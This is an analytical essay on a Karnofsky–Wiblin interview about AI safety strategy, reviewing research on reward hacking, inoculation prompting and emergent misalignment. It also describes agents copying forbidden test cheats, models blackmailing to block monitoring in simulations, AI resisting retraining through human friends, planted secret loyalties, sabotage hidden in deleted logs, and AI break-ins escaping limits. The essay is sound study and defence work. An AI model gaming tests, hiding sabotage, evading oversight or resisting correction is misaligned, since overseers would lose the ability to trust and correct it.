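Wiblin feared that the most reckless company near the frontier would determine the outcome, however good the others were. Karnofsky agreed that one careful company would achieve little by itself. But if its methods spread until well-behaved AIs controlled 90% of the resources, he saw no reason to expect the other 10% to win. Criminals ignore rules that bind the police, he said, yet most places keep reasonably good order. He imagined three leading companies with decent precautions, a second group with weaker ones, and a few irresponsible companies with none. In that scenario, the leaders' AIs would run most of the economy and spend some of their effort detecting and obstructing the bad AIs.

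The police comparison works because most crimes do limited damage and the police can respond afterwards. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a terrorist can ask every AI on the market for help and needs only one to provide it, and a single release could start a pandemic. Karnofsky called bioweapons a theoretical example that has never played out, and Wiblin knew of ideas for making defence easier than attack. But the lack of past cases is only limited reassurance, since AI might make these weapons easier to build.

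A sudden capabilities explosion could also let one company pull far ahead before the others could react. Karnofsky answered that this company might be a careful one, in which case a reckless latecomer would be outmatched. That is true, but the outcome then depends on which company pulls ahead, and he admitted there would be a problem if the less responsible companies were not behind.

Recklessness might help a company take the lead. Wiblin suggested that countries afraid of falling behind could hand military power to AI before they trusted it, and might buy from a company with poor safety practices because they needed its product. Karnofsky granted that this would weaken his argument. His case for the well-resourced side therefore depends on the safety tax staying low, since a high tax would tend to move resources toward companies that skipped safety measures.

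### Does a well-behaved majority stay that way?

The argument from resources also assumes that AIs that start out behaving well will continue to do so when they meet others that don't. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 AI agents, each a single working session of a model. The experiments studied reward hacking, which means getting a task scored as done without doing what was asked. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

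In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted in each network one agent that cheated persistently. By the fourth round after that agent appeared, 30% of agents were cheating where the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% where they gave warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of those without one. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated when a warning came before the system had accepted a cheat,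 and 82% when it came afterwards.

These results weaken the case for treating the share of well-behaved AIs as fixed. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and copies of one model are likely to share its weaknesses, so a large majority of well-behaved AIs is less secure than it looks. But cheating on a faulty test is very different from joining a takeover, and the agents had no honest way to pass. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any of Vaid's tests and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. The differences between models give some support to Karnofsky's view that how a company trains its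 AIs can change how they behave around AIs that misbehave.

### How much is one more step worth?

Some pessimists reject partial measures for a different reason. Karnofsky calls their view the "logistic success curve", after an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The standard version is p = 1/(1 + e^−x), where p is the chance of success and x measures how much useful work people have done. Raising x from −4 to −3 increases p from 1.8% to 4.7%. Raising x from −0.5 to 0.5 increases p from 38% to 62%, a gain of about eight times as many percentage points.

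So the two sides can agree about the curve but disagree about where humanity is on it. Odds of 50/50, which the podcast's summary attributes to Karnofsky, put humanity at x = 0, where extra work raises the chance of success most. Even his more guarded 2023 figure, a 10% chance of avoiding takeover, corresponds to about −2.2, and one step from there would raise the chance to 23%. If humanity starts at −4, the same step adds much less to the chance of success, but it still more than doubles that chance and lets later work start one step closer to the steep part of the curve.

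The curve's steepness also matters. If it were four times as steep, moving from −4 to −3 would raise the chance from about 1 in 9 million to 1 in 160,000, and modest improvements would look pointless until people were very near the threshold.

Wiblin said the pessimists believe that safety requires something like 100 things, of which people are doing perhaps half. Karnofsky thought they hold this view because they believe an advanced AI will almost inevitably remake the world in pursuit of some goal. If so, even a slightly wrong goal is fatal, and making the AI somewhat better behaved achieves almost nothing. Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand this belief and failed, because he sees misalignment and power-seeking as very different.

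People who place humanity low on the curve have reason to look for one very large step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in training, track AI chips to verify the cap, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Karnofsky does not object in principle, since he also thinks a world that shared his views would probably pause, but he doubts that the political will exists. Smaller safety measures would conflict with such an agreement only if they made it less likely, for instance by giving people a false sense of security, which he admits safety work can do.

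### Theft and sabotage

The value of partial success also depends on the danger. Karnofsky illustrated this with ten AI companies that have similarly capable models. If three make their models impossible to steal, a hostile government will steal from one of the other seven, and the world is hardly safer. Almost all the benefit comes when the tenth company is secure. By contrast, preventing sabotage helps even if only some companies manage it. An attacker might plant a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or AI, in the models of seven companies. The other three would still give people AI they could rely on, and each additional company protected would add to the supply. AIs that do a company's research might also plant such loyalties in their successors. For these reasons, Karnofsky was moving toward focusing more on preventing sabotage than on preventing theft.

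The contrast depends on the companies being roughly equal. If one were far ahead, protecting its model from theft would help a lot, because a thief couldn't get anything as good elsewhere. Equality is also a problem for the sabotage example, because three reliable companies out of ten hold about 30% of the resources, and by Karnofsky's own rule the side with more resources usually wins. He suggested that companies could overcome this by proving their models were clean and winning customers from those that couldn't. That would require a test for secret loyalties that convinced customers, and the test would have to come before the seven compromised models had done their damage.

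## What work does he want done, and how has it fared?

Building a test for secret loyalties is an example of what Karnofsky calls "well-scoped object-level work", which has a clear goal, addresses a danger directly instead of persuading others to worry about it, and lets the people doing it find out whether they succeeded. He told 80,000 Hours that little of this work existed around 2016 because AIs were too weak to be worth experimenting on. People who feared AI either theorised about alignment or tried to raise awareness, and neither group could tell whether it was making progress. When he wrote a series of posts arguing that this could be the most important century in history, he ended with a "Call to vigilance" because he had no action to recommend.

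This changed as models became more capable. They now misbehave without being prompted to, so researchers can try a remedy and count how often the misbehaviour recurs. Researchers also train AIs to scheme or deceive, as biologists breed laboratory animals with a disease they want to study.

According to the podcast's summary, the interview covers 39 projects. Many are alignment experiments, such as finding out whether AIs can pass each other messages that people can't detect. Others test capabilities, including whether a model could pretend to be less able than it is. Karnofsky also wants safeguards that catch a model helping someone build a weapon, and security that stops an AI from sabotaging the research it is doing. He thinks companies need written rules for when a model should obey its user, the business supplying it, or neither. In biosecurity, he wants people to develop and stockpile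 highly effective masks.

The list also includes the welfare of AIs and people's relationships with them. Karnofsky is interested in these partly because of how he pictures an early takeover attempt. He thinks an ambitious AI of roughly human ability would do better to befriend people than to release a bioweapon, which would turn everyone against it. It could then complain, perhaps accurately, that its makers treated it unfairly, and its human friends would make it awkward to retrain. He would like companies to let models end conversations, to ask models in several ways what they prefer, and perhaps to give them computing time to use as they choose. He also wants researchers to track how many people say they are in love with an AI.

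Karnofsky says the list covers only what he knows about, and he does not rank it. He advises people to identify several options that might each be the best, then choose the one they would enjoy and do well. He thinks people put slightly too much effort into federal policy, and he doubts that more public talk about the danger achieves much. When people in AI safety celebrate news, he sometimes wonders whether they are excited that the risk is falling or that others agree with them.

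### Telling a model that cheating is fine

One project Karnofsky enjoys describing addresses reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a task scored as done. Developers can try to make every exercise impossible to cheat on, but this is difficult and expensive. He described a cheaper remedy that "apparently somewhat works". During training, developers tell the model that cheating is fine and that only passing matters. When people start using the model, the developers tell it the opposite. Training still rewards the cheating, but the model learns to cheat with permission rather than against instructions.

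Two teams thought of this independently, and both published tests in October 2025 under the same name, inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to imitate programs that passed one visible test and failed on everything else. They added a request for that kind of program to each training example, then left the request out when they tested the model. It cheated less than a model trained without the request. Although every training example was a cheat, with two of the four wordings they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training.

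The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But it was sensitive to wording, and in the flattery experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer were correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Wichers and colleagues also note that developers have to know which misbehaviour to expect before they can ask for it. This seriously limits the method for Karnofsky's purposes, because he most fears misbehaviour that an AI would hide.

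Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When later tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change the model's general habits. They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples sharply reduced this effect for three datasets.

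In July 2025, Karnofsky said that nobody knew how a habit of faking success on small tasks would generalise. That November, in "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL", MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's coding exercises went on to reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research. In "Conditional misalignment", Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that inoculation reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's experiments, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude.

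Outsiders who tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings got mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models often learned to cheat, but only some became noticeably misaligned, and inoculation brought no clear benefit. This result is weak evidence against inoculation because the researchers tested it on only one small model, with a single training run for each wording, and used a setting that they later suspected had suppressed the misalignment they were looking for.

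Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, ran a better test. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, 103 programming problems with faulty tests and trained it by reinforcement learning five times under each condition. They scored its misalignment in simulated situations, including one where it could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat became more misaligned, except those told beforehand that cheating was acceptable, which scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

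Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this, speaking well of reward hacking and holding to its view when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. Karnofsky had praised this kind of work because people can tell whether it succeeded. Here, the obvious checks indicated success, and only a further experiment revealed that the training had increased misalignment.

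Inoculation can also hide misbehaviour from ordinary tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers that included 90 matching the biography of Adolf Hitler, with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. When tested without the instruction, the model almost never gave its name as Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When they restored the instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The model often gave its name as Hitler even when instructed never to adopt an unexpected character.

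The effect was weaker under conditions closer to Anthropic's. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, repeating the training instruction made GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened the effect. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much hidden misalignment remains in a model like Claude.

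In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated on nearly every task during training and almost never once the researchers removed the instruction. Developers want that result, but it also means the model can still cheat if given the right cue. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to look for such cues. Prompts bring back more of the bad behaviour when they produce internal activity similar to what the training instruction produced, and this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity in wording does. On the whole, inoculation supports Karnofsky's claim that low-effort measures can help, since it takes only a sentence or two and at least one leading company uses it, though it seems to confine bad behaviour more than remove it.

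### An AI disaster nobody recognises

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that an AI might cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl without anyone learning that it was responsible, so the disaster might not prompt the regulation that some people expect it would. Many business customers use AI under agreements that require the AI company to delete every exchange, so not even a court could recover it. If an AI used a customer's passwords to do damage, investigators might blame the customer. An AI could also work out which customers had these agreements and cause trouble only there. He compared the result to the argument over whether covid leaked from a laboratory, in which uncertainty about the cause makes it harder to respond.

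Keeping the records is technically easy, but customers have legitimate reasons to want them deleted. Karnofsky suggested storing them securely for a limited time, or offering customers higher usage limits in return for sharing some data. But if sharing is optional, a scheming AI like the one in his scenario can still choose the customers who decline. Compulsory storage would prevent that, but it would create a large collection of private conversations that thieves could target and governments could demand.

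In 2026, Anthropic searched for earlier break-ins by its own models, which it could do only because it had kept the transcripts. Its first search still missed one of the four break-ins, so companies also need reliable ways to search the records they keep.

### What responsible scaling policies were for

In 2023, Karnofsky developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In these policies, an AI company makes conditional promises. For example, if a model could help an ordinary person make a bioweapon, the company would ensure users could not easily talk it out of its rules. If a model could do AI research on its own, the company would have to argue convincingly in public that it had contained the risk of misaligned power-seeking. A company that could not meet the standard would hope to pause.

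Many people took this as a promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. Karnofsky said neither he nor METR intended that. Under METR's original materials, a company could continue if its rivals were pressing ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models, provided it was open about what was happening. He also said the policies put pressure on companies to prepare their defences in time and give regulators a working example to borrow from.

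Karnofsky said that after Anthropic adopted its policy, its security team said it could not comply without more staff, and got them. He also credited the policy with getting the company to give priority and resources to Constitutional Classifiers, its filters against misuse, because it had to satisfy a list of requirements before it could say it met its own standard. He said that most of the AI regulations that had passed or looked likely to pass borrowed heavily from policies like this one, although he found the overall state of regulation very disappointing.

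Karnofsky regretted that companies had made promises they could not sensibly keep. Some had promised strong protection against model theft partly to stop lone bioterrorists, but anyone with the resources to steal and run a frontier model probably has an easier way to do harm. Others had promised to pause, or let people think they had. Karnofsky argued that a careful company that paused alone would lose influence while barely reducing the danger. He had expected companies to revise their policies often, and was surprised that outsiders treated revisions as betrayals. By July 2025, he wanted the next generation of policies to drop the promises of unilateral pauses and make vaguer commitments. He thought these "sound worse, but they still have a lot of force".

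Wiblin understood why people felt let down. They wanted something that would hold companies to safety measures when the companies were most tempted to abandon them, and nothing else seemed likely to do it. Wiblin had once pressed Nick Joseph, who works on training at Anthropic, about what would happen if the company could not protect its models from a state such as China, and Joseph did not say that it would go ahead anyway. Karnofsky accepted that some companies had made promises they might have believed at the time but would not keep.

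The critics have a good point about incentives as well as trust. A target puts pressure on a company only if missing it has consequences. If the company can replace a hard target with a vague one when it falls behind, the pressure weakens just as the danger grows. Karnofsky partly acknowledged this by saying that the policies work best when their goals are ambitious but achievable. His example of such a goal, a convincing public case that power-seeking is under control, may not be achievable soon, judging by METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence.

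When Wiblin asked for questions on Twitter, the most upvoted by far was how capable an AI would have to be before Anthropic stopped. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and also showed concrete signs of wanting to, so capability alone would not decide it. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask whether stopping would prompt governments or rivals to act, or whether they would just dismiss it. This approach may be sensible, but nobody outside the company could check in advance whether it would keep to such a rule.

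### Which dangers come first?

Karnofsky worked with analysts connected to GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, to compare imagined threats with harms that have already happened. The comparison led him to rank cyberattacks low among the threats. Hackers have occasionally shut down infrastructure, but operators usually restart it by hand within hours, and physical attacks have done far more damage. He called even Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine "pretty underwhelming". Self-copying programs called worms have been more destructive, but automatic software updates have reduced the damage they do. He suggested that AI companies give defenders early access to models good at finding flaws. If attacks still got much worse, people could return to something like the security habits of 1990, with more identity checks and fewer systems online.

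He also did not worry that AI could talk strangers into anything. He argued that a million extra scientists would speed up a field of science, but that political campaigns already employ many clever people and still change very few votes. Studies that find large effects are often about topics people have hardly considered. He worried much more about AI companions, because they could exploit their relationship with the user.

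The Claude incidents of 2026 weaken his case for ranking cyberattacks low. None caused the mass destruction he had doubted, but they show that an AI can also use hacking to escape its limits. In his own takeover scenario, the AI tampers with the training of its successors, which amounts to a cyberattack on an AI company. He takes that danger very seriously but classifies it as sabotage, so his low ranking applies mainly to criminals and hostile states attacking targets other than AI companies.

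His method also favours threats with a history, but past attacks are little guide to a danger such as a mathematical weakness in a widely used form of encryption. That weakness would affect every system that depended on the encryption at once, and replacing it everywhere would be slow. Updates can repair a flaw in one program, and extra identity checks can protect a bank account, but both rely on encryption to prove who is sending what.

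Karnofsky put AI research near the top. He regards inventing technology as humanity's superpower and the most likely way for a weaker side to defeat a stronger one. In a conflict with AIs, people would start with most of the resources and the advantage of defending, so the AIs would probably need better technology to win. Automating AI research could also set off a capabilities explosion. Models' ability to do AI research is also unusually easy to monitor, because companies already try every day to get their models to do it. As far as he knew, nobody was making a similar effort with robotics.

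Karnofsky ranked human power grabs close to AI takeover as a risk. He thought them somewhat less likely but at least as bad, since a human ruler might be vindictive. The ruler might be a head of state who automated an army before anyone else did, or someone at an AI company who had made its models secretly loyal. To prevent this, a company could record every change to a model's training and require others to approve it, even when the chief executive wanted it. It could also train AIs to refuse to help with a coup. Whether they should report one is a harder question, because an AI that informs on its users will sometimes accuse innocent people. Karnofsky said he had no plan to get the risk below 1%, only ideas that would reduce it.

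### Could the work do harm?

Despite his enthusiasm, Karnofsky thinks any one project is only slightly more likely to help the long-run future than to damage it. When Wiblin suggested odds of 51 to 49, Karnofsky said they were probably worse. Alignment research might give people false confidence, draw effort away from a better approach, or help a dictator control his AIs. Concentrating AI in a few hands makes it easier to police misaligned systems, but also easier for people to seize power. Someone could do excellent safety work and still cause net harm by annoying the wrong official. Wiblin thought odds of 60 to 40 were reasonable over the next few decades, and Karnofsky largely accepted this for people with narrower aims.

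He still expects doubling the whole field to do more good than these odds suggest, because mistakes across many projects partly cancel out. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of helping, and all are independent and equally important. With 1,000 projects, the chance that more of them help than harm is about 73%, and with 10,000 it is about 98%. But safety projects are not independent. If they all make companies more willing to build dangerous systems, adding more of them will not cancel out that harm.
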